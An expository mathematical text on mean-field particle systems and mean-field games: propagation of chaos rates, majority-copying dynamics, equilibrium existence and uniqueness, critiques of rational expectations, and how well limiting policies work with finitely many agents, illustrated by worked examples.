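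The probability of any event differs between the group of $k$ agents and $k$ independent agents by at most $\sqrt{H_k/2}$, which is of order $k/N$. Researchers had apparently believed that $\sqrt{k/N}$ was the best possible rate. When agents have infinitely many possible states, exchangeability alone gives Diaconis and Freedman's bound, $k(k-1)/N$. For 1,000 agents out of 100,000, that bound is about 10, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, while $k/N$ is 0.01. Lacker's bound also compares the group with independent agents, whereas Diaconis and Freedman's allows any mixture of independent distributions. However, the constant in Lacker's bound still grows exponentially with time, and the proof needs noise in every agent's motion.

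A simple example shows that this rate is the best possible. Suppose all agents start at 0, and each has unit noise and the drift $-aX^i$ minus $b$ times the average of the others. The states are then jointly Gaussian, and any two agents are slightly negatively correlated because the drift pushes each agent against the average of the others. Within a group of $k$ agents, the differences between agents have exactly the distribution they would have under independence. Only the group's total differs. Its variance is too small by a fraction of order $k/N$, so the relative entropy $H_k$ is of order $(k/N)^2$. For $a = b = 1$, after a long time, the fraction is about $k/(2N)$. With ten agents out of 1,000, it is half a percent, $H_k$ is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$, and the probability of any event involving the ten is within 0.2 percentage points of its value under independence.

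Later work extended the $(k/N)^2$ rate to less regular systems. *Sharp local propagation of chaos for mean field particles with W^{-1,∞} kernels* (Wang, 2024) covers some interactions that become infinitely strong at short range, such as those between vortices in a fluid, if they are weak enough relative to the noise. *Sharp propagation of chaos for McKean-Vlasov equation with non constant diffusion coefficient* (Grass, Guillin and Poquet, 2024) allows the noise to depend mildly on the population.

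### How the error grows with time

The exponential constant in the twin proof is a worst case, and in many systems the error grows far more slowly or not at all. Suppose commuters like to travel when others do, so that each one's departure time drifts toward the current average $\bar X$:

$$dX^i = -(X^i - \bar X)\,dt + dB^i .$$

When we average these equations, the drifts cancel because the deviations from the average add up to zero. This leaves the average of $N$ independent Brownian motions, which has variance $t/N$. The average state therefore stays constant in the limit $N \to \infty$.

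For $N = 100$, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1 at time 1 and 1 at time 100. The commuters are spread around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.7. By time 100, the crowd has typically moved by more than its own width, so its position no longer matches the limiting description. The correlation between two commuters is 0.013 at time 1 and 0.67 at time 100. With 10,000 commuters, the standard deviation of the average would not reach 1 until time 10,000.

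Nothing in this system holds the average in place. A pull of strength $\kappa$ toward a fixed departure time, such as the start of the working day, adds a drift $-\kappa X^i$. The average then feels the same pull, and its variance is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-2\kappa t}}{2\kappa N},$$

which never exceeds $1/(2\kappa N)$. With 100 commuters and $\kappa = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the average stays below 0.23 forever.

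Errors do grow exponentially in a system where each agent's drift equals the population average, $dX^i = \bar X\,dt + dB^i$. The variance of the average is then $(e^{2t}-1)/(2N)$. With 10,000 agents, its standard deviation is 0.018 at time 1 but passes 1 just before time 5. Multiplying the population by 100 delays this by only 2.3 units of time. So for some systems, the mean-field approximation holds only for a time that grows logarithmically with $N$, as in the twin proof.

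Chaintron and Diez describe a theorem by Malrieu that identifies a class of systems in which the error stays bounded. An outside force has to pull any two agents toward each other at a rate of at least some $\rho > 0$, and the interactions between agents must not push them apart. The gap between an agent and its twin then obeys

$$g'(t) \le -\rho\, g(t) + \frac{C}{\sqrt N}$$

for some constant $C$, where $g$ is now the root mean square gap. The only change from the earlier inequality is that the gap now shrinks on its own, so it never exceeds $C/(\rho\sqrt N)$. Without the outside force, the theorem fails for the reason that the commuters illustrate. If the agents attract one another strongly enough, it still holds for their positions relative to the average, which is often what one wants to know about a flock or a swarm.

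*Sharp uniform-in-time propagation of chaos* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2022) proves the $(k/N)^2$ bound for all times. The proof requires the noise to be strong relative to the interaction and to smooth out any departure from $\mu_t$ at a guaranteed rate (a log-Sobolev inequality). The second condition adds a term $-c\,H_k$ to the inequality for $H_k$, so old correlations decay while new ones form. For an intermediate range of noise, the paper proves only a slower rate and leaves open whether it is the best possible. If the noise is weaker still, no general bound for all times can exist.

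### Agents that copy the majority

The Curie-Weiss model, which began as a model of magnets, shows what goes wrong when the noise is weak. Each of $N$ agents holds one of two options, $+1$ or $-1$, and $m$ is the average, so that $m = 0.2$ means 60% hold $+1$. Each agent reconsiders at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and then chooses $+1$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta m}}{e^{\beta m} + e^{-\beta m}}.$$

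The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At $\beta = 0$ each agent picks either option with equal probability, and at very large $\beta$ agents nearly always choose the majority's option.

The average value of a new choice is the probability of $+1$ minus the probability of $-1$, which is $\tanh(\beta m)$. In the limit of many agents, $m$ therefore follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tanh(\beta m) - m,$$

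and it stops moving when $m = \tanh(\beta m)$. This is the equation for the magnet without an outside field. The value $m = 0$ always solves it. To see whether there are others, compare the two sides for positive $m$. The curve $\tanh(\beta m)$ starts with slope $\beta$ and becomes ever flatter. If $\beta \le 1$, it lies below the line $m$ throughout, and 0 is the only solution. If $\beta > 1$, it starts out above the line and crosses it once, so there is one positive solution and, by symmetry, one negative solution. At $\beta = 1.5$ these are about 0.86 and $-0.86$, with 93% of the agents on one side.

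Populations below the transition at $\beta = 1$ dampen a majority, while those above it amplify one. If 60% of the agents hold $+1$, an agent who reconsiders chooses $+1$ with probability 0.55 at $\beta = 0.5$, so the majority shrinks. At $\beta = 1.5$ the probability is 0.65, so the majority grows.

Suppose 10,000 agents with $\beta = 1.5$ begin by tossing fair coins. In the limit of infinitely many agents, $m$ is exactly 0 and stays there. With 10,000 agents, $m$ starts about 0.01 away from 0. Close to 0 this deviation grows at the rate $\beta - 1 = 0.5$, so it is large after about 9 units of time, and soon afterwards $m$ is near 0.86 or $-0.86$ with equal probability. Two given agents then agree with probability 0.87, compared with 0.5 if they were independent. A shared coin toss would produce the same kind of mixture, but here it comes from the agents' own small initial imbalance. Propagation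 of chaos still holds at any fixed time, but it breaks down here because the deviation takes a time of order $\log N$ to become large.

If the population starts with a clear majority for $+1$, the limit describes it well for much longer, but not forever. In the limit, $m$ settles at 0.86 and stays there. In a finite population, an agent who reconsiders always has some chance of choosing the minority option, and eventually enough agents do so in a short time to flip the majority. Over a very long time, the population spends half its time on each side, and the long-run average of $m$ is 0.

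The finite population thus has one long-run distribution while the limit has several, and Chaintron and Diez explain that this mismatch occurs in a wide class of systems. In an example from Lacker and Le Flem, agents on a circle are drawn toward one another's positions (the Kuramoto model). If the attraction is strong enough, the limit has infinitely many equilibria, one for each place where the agents might gather, while the finite system has a single equilibrium in which every gathering place is equally likely. If a bound held for all times, that single distribution would have to be close to all of the limit's equilibria at once, which is impossible.

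How long a majority lasts follows from counting. If each agent looks only at the others, the long-run probability of an average $m$ is roughly proportional to $e^{N F(m)}$, with

$$F(m) = \frac{\beta m^2}{2} - \frac{1+m}{2}\log\frac{1+m}{2} - \frac{1-m}{2}\log\frac{1-m}{2}.$$

The first term increases with agreement, and the other two reflect the number of ways to arrange the agents, which is largest when they are evenly split between the two options. At $\beta = 1.5$, $F$ is larger at $m = 0.86$ than at $m = 0$ by about 0.115. To flip, the population must pass through an even split, which is less likely than a clear majority by a factor of about $e^{0.115N}$, and the average wait for a flip grows with $N$ at the same exponential rate. With 20 agents, going from 19 on one side to 19 on the other takes about 140 units of time on average. A flip takes about a million units with 100 agents and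 about $10^{51}$ with 1,000.

A majority among a thousand agents at $\beta = 1.5$ is therefore permanent for practical purposes. It is much less stable closer to the transition. At $\beta = 1.1$, the two solutions are about 0.5 and $-0.5$, the difference in $F$ is only 0.0067, and the majority among a thousand agents switches sides about once every 40,000 units of time.

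## What is an equilibrium when each agent plays against a distribution?

When agents choose their own policies, the policy and the population flow determine each other. A mean-field equilibrium is therefore a policy and a flow that meet two conditions: optimality (the policy is optimal against the flow) and consistency (the policy produces that flow when everyone uses it).

### The gathering game

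Suppose a large crowd is scattered along a street. Everyone would like to end up near the others, but walking is tiring. An agent starts at a random point $z$ with mean $\mu$ (in this game a number, not a distribution) and moves by $u$. If $m$ is the average final position of the crowd, she pays

$$\frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{c\,(z+u-m)^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the effort of walking, and the second is the penalty for ending up away from the crowd. The number $c$ sets how much the penalty matters.

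To find the best move against a given $m$, set the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero, which gives $u + c(z+u-m) = 0$ and therefore

$$u = \frac{c\,(m-z)}{1+c}.$$

So she walks a fraction $c/(1+c)$ of the way to $m$. If everyone does this, the average final position is

$$\mu + \frac{c\,(m-\mu)}{1+c} = \frac{\mu + c\,m}{1+c},$$

and this equals $m$ only if $m = \mu$. The crowd gathers around the mean of its starting points.

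With $c = 1$, everyone walks halfway to the mean. An agent who starts 3 km from the mean walks 1.5 km, and the effort and the remaining distance each add 1.125 to her loss, for a total of 2.25. Staying put or walking all the way would give a loss of 4.5. Only the forecast $m = \mu$ comes true. If $\mu = 0$ and everyone expects $m = 8$, they all walk halfway to 8, and the average ends up at 4.

The agent treats $m$ as fixed, although it is an average of choices like hers. In *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang, Malhamé and Caines consider letting the distribution change with the policy during the optimisation, but reject this because one agent's change of policy has a negligible effect on the distribution in a large population. Letting the distribution change with the policy would describe a planner who changes everyone's policy at once.

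In control engineering, certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were exact. Under the Nash certainty equivalence principle, each agent treats the population flow as an external signal, and the agents' resulting behaviour must reproduce it. In their longer paper, Huang and colleagues describe this with two maps. One takes a flow to the best policy against it, and the other takes a policy to the flow it produces. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the two maps applied in turn, meaning a flow they return unchanged. In the gathering game, the combined map takes $m$ to $(\mu + cm)/(1+c)$.

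### Equilibrium in discrete time

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, define the equilibrium for games with finitely many states and actions. Let the game run over time steps $0, 1, \dots, T$ from a given distribution $\mu_0$. Against a flow $\mu_0, \dots, \mu_T$, the representative agent's total reward is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_n r_n(X_n, a_n, \mu_n)\big]$, and the equilibrium policy $\pi$ has to maximise it. The flow also has to satisfy

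$$\mu_{n+1}(y) = \sum_x \mu_n(x) \sum_a \pi_n(a \mid x)\, p_n(y \mid x, a, \mu_n),$$

which adds up everyone who arrives in state $y$ when the whole population uses $\pi$.

With the flow fixed, the agent can solve her problem from the end. Let $V_n(x)$ be the most she can expect to earn from step $n$ on if she is in state $x$. Then

$$V_n(x) = \max_a \Big[ r_n(x,a,\mu_n) + \sum_y p_n(y \mid x,a,\mu_n)\, V_{n+1}(y) \Big],$$

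with $V_{T+1} = 0$. The values run backward in time, while the distributions run forward.

For example, suppose an audience has to leave a theatre through one door within three minutes. In each minute, a person is waiting inside, in the doorway, or gone. A minute of waiting costs 1, and a minute in the doorway costs 4 times the share of the audience in the doorway. If people leave in all three minutes, leaving must cost the same in each minute in equilibrium. If $s_1, s_2, s_3$ are the shares that leave in each minute, then $4s_1 = 1 + 4s_2 = 2 + 4s_3$. Since the shares add up to 1, they are 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12.

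| Minute | Share in the doorway | Cost of leaving now | Cost of waiting a minute, then leaving | Chance that a person still inside leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 7/3 | 1 + 4/3 = 7/3 | 7/12 |
| 2 | 4/12 | 4/3 | 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 1/3 | not allowed | 1 |

We can check optimality by reading the costs from the bottom row up. Leaving and waiting cost the same wherever both are possible, so any mixture of the two is optimal. We can check consistency by reading the last column from the top down. After 7/12 of the audience have left, 5/12 remain, and 4/5 of those are 4/12 of the audience. The rules are the same in every minute, but the policy changes because the crowd thins out. As Laurière and colleagues point out, an optimal policy generally depends on time when the population changes.

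When the population's distribution no longer changes over time, a single distribution $\mu^*$ can replace the flow. In a stationary equilibrium, the policy doesn't depend on time and maximises the discounted reward $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_n \gamma^n r(X_n, a_n, \mu^*)\big]$, and $\mu^*$ stays the same from one step to the next when everyone uses that policy. Individual agents still change state. The starting distribution is part of the solution, whereas in the finite-horizon version it is given. The oblivious equilibrium of Weintraub and colleagues, in which firms respond to the long-run average state of their industry, is based on the same idea.

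The stationary version is easier to compute, but it doesn't describe how the population reaches $\mu^*$, and its policy may not be optimal until then. Laurière and colleagues describe a compromise in which agents respond to a weighted average of the distributions at all times, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. The starting distribution still matters in this version, but the policy need not depend on time. In a game that people play only once, like the choice between bridge and tunnel, the policy and the population distribution are the same object, so an equilibrium is a distribution that is a best reply to itself.

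### Equilibrium in continuous time

In continuous time, the two conditions become a pair of differential equations. Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, derives them for an agent who chooses her velocity $\alpha$ and whose state $X_t$ is also subject to noise, so that $dX_t = \alpha\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t$. She earns $f(X_t, \mu_t) - \alpha^2/2$ per unit of time and $g(X_T, \mu_T)$ at the final time $T$.

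Let $v(t,x)$ be the most she can expect to earn from time $t$ on if she is at $x$. Over a short time $dt$ she earns $(f - \alpha^2/2)\,dt$, and the value of her position changes on average by

$$\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \alpha\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}\Big)\,dt .$$

Under the best choice of $\alpha$, the two add up to zero, because $v$ already counts everything she can expect to earn. The best $\alpha$ maximises $\alpha\,\partial v/\partial x - \alpha^2/2$, so it is $\alpha = \partial v/\partial x$. She moves in the direction in which the value rises, and faster where it rises more steeply. Substituting this gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

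$$-\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = f(x,\mu_t) + \frac12\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial x^2}, \qquad v(T,x) = g(x,\mu_T).$$

If everyone moves at this velocity, the population density $\mu(t,x)$ follows the Fokker-Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Big(\mu\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \mu}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \mu(0,x) = \mu_0(x).$$

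The first term on the right moves the agents along at their chosen velocity, and the second spreads them out.

The value equation starts from a known condition at time $T$ and the distribution equation from one at time 0. Neither can be solved first, because the value depends on the future distribution and the distribution depends on the value. Lacker uses two much simpler equations, $x' = y$ and $y' = -x$, with $x(0) = 0$ and $y(T) = a$, to illustrate what can go wrong. If both conditions were given at time 0, there would always be exactly one solution. With one condition at each end, the solutions are $x = k\sin t$, $y = k\cos t$, where $k\cos T = a$. For $T = \pi/2$, there is no solution if $a \neq 0$ and there are infinitely many if $a = 0$.

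The gathering game can be solved in this form too. Let the agent pay $\alpha^2/2$ per unit of time for moving and $\lambda(X_T - m)^2/2$ at the end. Her best velocity is

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda\,(m - x)}{1 + \lambda(T-t)},$$

which reduces her expected distance from $m$ by a factor of $1 + \lambda T$ over the whole game. The average final position is therefore $m + (\mu - m)/(1+\lambda T)$, the same as in the one-step version with $c = \lambda T$, and consistency again forces $m = \mu$. The noise averages out across the crowd.

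### When does an equilibrium exist?

Existence proofs apply a fixed-point theorem to the combined map. For a game that people play once, let $F(a,p)$ be the reward for action $a$ when the others' actions have distribution $p$. Lacker proves that an equilibrium exists if $F$ is continuous in both arguments and the set of actions is compact, which for actions on a line means closed and bounded. He uses Kakutani's theorem, which applies to maps that assign a set of replies to each point. The theorem requires a closed graph, meaning that a limit of best replies is itself a best reply. It also requires any mixture of two best replies to be a best reply, which is always true here.

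In the bridge-and-tunnel game, every driver's best reply is the bridge if fewer than half of the drivers take it, and the tunnel if more than half do. If exactly half take the bridge, any split of drivers between the two is a best reply. On a graph, the best-reply share for the bridge drops from 1 to 0 at one half, and the equilibrium lies on the vertical line connecting the two levels.

An equilibrium may not exist if payoffs are discontinuous in the distribution of actions. Suppose drivers choose between a free tunnel and a bridge whose operator pays each driver 1 if fewer than half use it and fines each one 1 otherwise. Every driver prefers the bridge when fewer than half use it and the tunnel when half or more do, so no split of drivers is an equilibrium.

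For the continuous-time game, Lacker assumes that $f$ and $g$ are bounded and smooth. He shows that the best policy is unique and changes continuously with the flow, and that all the resulting flows lie in one compact set. Schauder's theorem then gives a fixed point. His result doesn't cover the gathering game, whose cost is unbounded, even though that game's equilibrium is easy to find by hand. Carmona and Delarue's (2012) first existence result in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games* had the same gap, and some of their most technical proofs close it.

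These theorems do not show how to find an equilibrium, and they do not rule out there being several. If the combined map is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two flows closer together by at least some fixed factor, then there is only one equilibrium, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting guess converges to it. In the gathering game, the map multiplies the distance between two guesses by $c/(1+c)$, so with $c = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ a first guess of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1.

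In general the factor grows with the length of the game, and Lacker obtains a contraction only for short horizons. Huang and colleagues obtain one for an infinite horizon with discounted costs, if the agents' movements and costs are not too sensitive to the population.

### When is it unique?

Monotonicity, a condition due to Lasry and Lions, guarantees uniqueness for any horizon. In a game that people play once, it requires that

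$$\sum_a \big(F(a,p) - F(a,q)\big)\big(p(a) - q(a)\big) < 0$$

for any two different distributions $p$ and $q$. Roughly, if the population shifts from $q$ to $p$, the actions that gain people become less attractive relative to those that lose them.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are two different equilibria. In an equilibrium, people take only actions that are best against the distribution, so switching to any other mix of actions does not pay:

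$$\sum_a F(a,p)\,p(a) \ge \sum_a F(a,p)\,q(a), \qquad \sum_a F(a,q)\,q(a) \ge \sum_a F(a,q)\,p(a).$$

Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to the left gives

$$\sum_a \big(F(a,p) - F(a,q)\big)\big(p(a) - q(a)\big) \ge 0,$$

which contradicts monotonicity. In the bridge-and-tunnel game, with bridge shares $s$ and $s'$, the sum is $-20(s-s')^2$, so the even split is the only equilibrium.

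Laurière and colleagues describe a well-known example in which people choose where to put their towels on a beach. The reward at position $a$ is $-|a - a_0| - \ln p(a)$, where $a_0$ is the position of an ice cream stall and $p(a)$ is the density of towels. At equilibrium, no part of the beach is empty, because an empty spot would give an infinite reward. Every spot must therefore give the same reward, which makes $p(a)$ proportional to $e^{-|a-a_0|}$. If the beach is 1 unit long with the stall in the middle, the density is about 1.27 at the stall and 0.77 at either end. Because the logarithm increases with the density, the game is monotone and has no other equilibrium.

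The proof for games over time similarly takes two equilibria and compares what each policy earns against each flow. Each policy is optimal against its own flow, which gives two inequalities. The reward for an agent's own effort depends only on her policy, so it cancels when the inequalities are added, leaving the monotonicity expression for $f$, summed over time, plus the one for $g$. This cancellation requires effort and crowding to enter the reward separately. The agents' movements also must not depend on the population, since otherwise the same policy would lead to different states against different flows. This second requirement excludes many traffic models, where a full road slows the cars on it.

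The gathering game violates monotonicity. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average positions in two distributions, the expression equals $c(m_1 - m_2)^2$, which is positive because the agents like company. The equilibrium is unique anyway because the agents also dislike walking, which keeps them from following the crowd all the way. If they didn't mind walking, everyone would go exactly where they expected the others to be, and every point on the street would be an equilibrium.

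Lacker gives a coordination game in which each agent chooses $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ and earns $a(m - r)$, where $m$ is the share who choose 1 and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, choosing 1 could mean adopting a messaging app that costs $r$ and is worth $m$ to each user. With $r = 0.3$, there are three equilibria. If nobody has the app, no one wants it, and if everybody has it, each person gains 0.7. If exactly 30% have it, adopting and not adopting are equally good, but this equilibrium is fragile, since at 31% everyone wants to join. Everyone prefers the equilibrium with full adoption, but the two equilibrium conditions do not determine which of the three occurs.

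### Can agents really forecast the population?

The consistency condition assumes that agents correctly predict what everyone else will do, which economists call rational expectations. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, object that rational expectations require each agent to know every other agent's policy in every state and to use these policies to forecast the whole distribution.

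This requirement is modest in small examples, where agents forecast a single number (the gathering game) or three shares (the theatre). It is also harmless when a designer computes the flow in advance and programs the policy into a fleet of robots, but it is hard to defend as a description of people in an economy. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, gives the example of someone considering a mortgage. In standard models with households of differing wealth, she would forecast interest rates by forecasting the distribution of assets across the entire economy.

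A household cares only about interest rates and wages, but it can't predict tomorrow's values from today's alone. Suppose households save half of whatever they own above 40. Two households with 50 each save 10 between them, while one with 90 and one with 10 save 25. Total wealth is 100 in both cases, so in a simple model the interest rate is the same today, but next year's rate differs. If shocks also hit the whole economy (common noise), the distribution becomes random, and the household's value function has to take the entire distribution as an input. The equation for this function is called the master equation.

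Moll thinks it implausible that households solve a problem that the best available numerical methods cannot. He also notes the irony that rational expectations, which spread in the 1970s partly because they made models easy to compute, make these models hard to compute.

Moll and Ryzhik propose that agents forecast the few prices they care about directly. The value function then depends on the agent's own state and those prices instead of a distribution. The computation no longer has to alternate between the two equations until their solutions agree. At each moment, one solves the value equation for the current forecast, moves the population forward a short step in time, and updates the forecast.

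The simplest rule for updating is adaptive expectations. If $p$ is the actual price and $\hat p$ the forecast, then

$$\frac{d\hat p}{dt} = \kappa\,(p - \hat p),$$

so the forecast moves toward the price at a rate $\kappa$. In least-squares learning, in its simplest form, the forecast is the average of all past prices, which amounts to replacing $\kappa$ by $1/t$.

If people play the gathering game every day with $c = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, both rules lead to the equilibrium. When they expect the crowd at 8, it ends up at 4. If their forecast moves halfway toward the outcome each day, it goes from 8 to 6, then 4.5, and so on toward 0, although nobody knows the distribution of starting points. If they instead forecast the average of all past outcomes, the error shrinks only about as fast as one over the square root of the number of days. In the app example with adaptive forecasts, the initial forecast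 determines which equilibrium people reach. Everyone ends up with the app if the initial forecast is above 30%, and nobody does if it is below.

Moll recounts that Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott rejected adaptive expectations in 1971 because adaptive forecasts can differ persistently from actual prices, which hurts the forecasters even though they could easily correct the errors. If prices rise steadily, for instance, an adaptive forecast is always too low. Lucas later raised a related problem, that beliefs fixed from outside the model do not respond when the government changes its policy, although real people's would. Moll therefore wants any replacement for rational expectations to be easy to compute, fit the evidence on how people form expectations, and let beliefs respond to what happens in the model.

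Moll and Ryzhik try to meet these demands by letting agents estimate a simple law for how prices move and revise it as data come in. This removes the distribution from the agents' problem, but the value equation has to be solved again whenever the estimate changes. Moll acknowledges in his essay that he knows the problem but not the solution.

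## How well does the limiting equilibrium work in a game with finitely many agents?

There are two ways to test a mean-field equilibrium against a game with $N$ agents. One is to give its policy to every agent and measure the exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by deviating. The other is to compute the exact equilibria of games with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents and see whether they approach the mean-field equilibrium. The two tests can give different results. *On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra et al., 2018) studies a game with three mean-field equilibria. In a large finite game, no agent can gain much by deviating from any of the three, but the exact equilibria approach only one of them as $N$ grows.

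### The limiting policy is nearly an equilibrium

Suppose $N$ agents play for $H$ time steps and all use a mean-field equilibrium policy $\pi$, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. To bound the exploitability of $\pi$, Yardim and colleagues first analyze the population, then the payoffs, and then how deviating compares with conforming.

Let $e_n$ be the expected distance between the empirical distribution and the population distribution at step $n$, adding up the differences over all states. At the start the agents are independent, so $e_0$ is at most $C/\sqrt N$, where $C$ depends on the number of states. The population map takes a distribution to the next one when everyone uses $\pi$. If its Lipschitz constant is $L$, it turns a distance of $e_n$ into at most $L e_n$. The agents' random moves add a new sampling error, so

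$$e_{n+1} \le L\,e_n + \frac{C}{\sqrt N}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e_n \le \frac{C}{\sqrt N}\,(1 + L + \dots + L^n).$$

If one agent uses a different policy, she adds only a term of order $1/N$.

Let $J_N(\pi')$ be the expected total reward of an agent who uses $\pi'$ while the other $N-1$ use $\pi$, and let $V(\pi')$ be her expected total reward against the population flow in the limiting game. These can differ because the distribution of agents at step $n$ differs from the population flow by $e_n$. This changes her rewards and her transition probabilities, and the latter slightly change how likely she is to be in each state later on. If rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the distribution, both effects at each step are at most a constant times the sum of the distances up to that step. Summing over the $H$ steps gives a $\delta_N$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ such that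 $J_N(\pi')$ and $V(\pi')$ differ by at most $\delta_N$ for every $\pi'$.

The comparison is then one line:

$$J_N(\pi') \le V(\pi') + \delta_N \le V(\pi) + \delta_N \le J_N(\pi) + 2\delta_N .$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi$ is optimal against the flow. The bound on $e_n$ already used consistency, the condition that $\pi$ produces the flow. An agent therefore gains at most $2\delta_N$ by deviating, so $\pi$ is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon of order $1/\sqrt N$.

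Yardim and colleagues let the deviating agent use only the time and her own state. An agent who sees everyone's state can do better, but not by a larger order in $N$, because no policy, however well informed, earns more than $V(\pi)$ against the fixed flow, and the real crowd stays within order $1/\sqrt N$ of that flow.

### An exact calculation

The gathering game shows how pessimistic the general bound can be. In its one-step version with $c = 1$, $N$ agents start at independent random points with mean 0 and variance 1, and each sees only her own starting point $z$. In the limiting equilibrium, everyone walks halfway to 0.

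Suppose the others do this and one agent considers some other move $u$. Her own final position $z+u$ makes up $1/N$ of the average, so her distance from the average is $(1-1/N)(z+u)$ minus a random term that depends only on the others and has mean zero. Apart from a constant that she cannot influence, her expected loss is

$$\frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{k\,(z+u)^2}{2}, \qquad k = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^2 .$$

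This is the limiting problem with $k$ in place of $c$, so she should walk a fraction $k/(1+k)$ of the way to 0. With ten agents that is 44.8% instead of 50%. She walks a little less because the average moves with her. Her expected gain over walking halfway is

$$\frac{(1-k)^2}{8(1+k)} \approx \frac{1}{4N^2},$$

which is 0.0025 for ten agents and 0.000025 for 100, out of a total loss of about 0.24 and 0.25. Her best reply is the same whatever fraction of the way to 0 the others walk, so $k/(1+k)$ is also an exact equilibrium of the finite game. It differs from the limiting $1/2$ by about $1/(2N)$.

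The gain shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt N$ for two reasons. First, the general proof uses the size of each fluctuation in the crowd but not its sign. If payoffs are smooth and the agent can't see the fluctuations, the upward and downward ones cancel to first order, which leaves an effect of order $1/N$. Second, near the minimum of a smooth loss, a small mistake raises the loss roughly in proportion to the mistake's square. Walking $1/2$ of the way instead of $k/(1+k)$ is a mistake of order $1/N$, so it raises the loss by order $1/N^2$.

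An agent who could see all the starting points would know where the crowd was going to end up, typically at a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ from 0. Her cost is smooth near its minimum, so her gain from knowing this scales with the square of the distance and is of order $1/N$. A driver with a live traffic feed chooses between two routes instead of making a small adjustment near a minimum, so she saves the full difference in travel time by taking the faster one.

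| Who deviates | Gain among 100 agents | Gain among 10,000 agents | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who sees the traffic | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds | $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Driver who does not | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds | $1/N$ |
| Walker who sees all starting points | 0.00064 | 0.0000062 | $1/N$ |
| Walker who sees only her own | 0.000025 | 0.0000000025 | $1/N^2$ |

The guarantee is weaker if payoffs are rougher than Lipschitz. *A rank-based mean field game in the strong formulation* (Bayraktar and Zhang, 2016) analyses a contest in which players choose how much effort to make and receive a reward at the end that depends on their rank. A player's rank is the fraction of players she beats or ties with, and a change of $d$ in rank changes the reward by at most a constant times $d^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. The limiting policy is then an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon of order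 $N^{-\alpha/2}$, which is $1/\sqrt N$ for a Lipschitz reward. If the reward is the square root of the rank, then $\alpha = 1/2$, and cutting the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as many players instead of 100 times. The theorem does not cover a prize that goes only to the top tenth, because the reward jumps at the cutoff.

Their proof is short because the players affect one another only through the final ranking. The other players' paths are exactly independent, so there is no error to track from step to step. The bound also holds under common noise, because a shock that moves every player by the same amount leaves the ranks unchanged.

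The bounds can be much weaker when agents move through a space of several dimensions. Yardim and colleagues list an earlier result by Carmona and Delarue, with a bound of order $N^{-1/(d+4)}$ in $d$ dimensions. Even in one dimension, making that bound ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many agents.

### Errors that grow with the length of the game

The constant in front of $1/\sqrt N$ depends on the horizon. When $L$ is not 1, Yardim and colleagues obtain an exploitability of at most order

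$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1 - L^H}{1-L},$$

and when $L = 1$ it is $H^3/\sqrt N$. Leaving constants aside, to bring the bound below 1 in a game of ten steps takes a million agents if $L = 1$ and about ten billion if $L = 2$. Many models avoid the exponential growth because the agents' movements don't depend on the crowd, even if their rewards do. In that case the population map cannot increase distances.

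An exponential upper bound might only reflect a crude proof. Yardim and colleagues rule this out with a game in which the limiting policy really does fail. It has six states. At even steps every agent is on the left or on the right and chooses action A or B. She then spends one step in one of four states that record her side and her choice, and collects her reward there. Afterwards all agents go left or right at random. If $x$ is the share who were on the left, each agent goes left with probability

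$$\frac12 + 8\Big(x - \frac12\Big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Action A pays in proportion to the share of agents on the chooser's own side, and action B in proportion to the share on the other side, scaled so that the larger share pays about 1. A small bonus for the rarer action makes the mean-field equilibrium unique. In that equilibrium, half the agents are on each side at every even step, A and B pay the same, and everyone chooses between them by tossing a fair coin.

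With finitely many agents, the split never stays exactly even for long. A million agents who start at random typically miss an even split by 0.05 percentage points. The map multiplies this error by 8 every two steps, so it grows to 0.4 points, then 3.2, then about 26. By the eighth step, essentially everyone is on the same side, and they stay together. The proof has to allow for new sampling errors at each step, so it uses a growth factor of only 5. With that factor, the error reaches full size after $2\log_5\sqrt N$ steps, which is 8.6 for a million agents. At the actual rate of growth, the population would have to be 64 times larger to stay close to the limit for two more steps.

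Once everyone is on one side, the reward is about 1 for A and about 0 for B. An agent who always chooses A gets twice the reward of those who go on tossing coins, so the exploitability grows in proportion to the length of the game. No policy could have kept the crowd balanced, because choosing A or B doesn't affect who goes left or right. But Yardim and colleagues note that the finite game does have a good policy, which uses the same rule at every time and has an exploitability per step of at most order $(\log N)/H$. Solving the limiting game doesn't lead to this policy, because the crowd never ends up on one side there.

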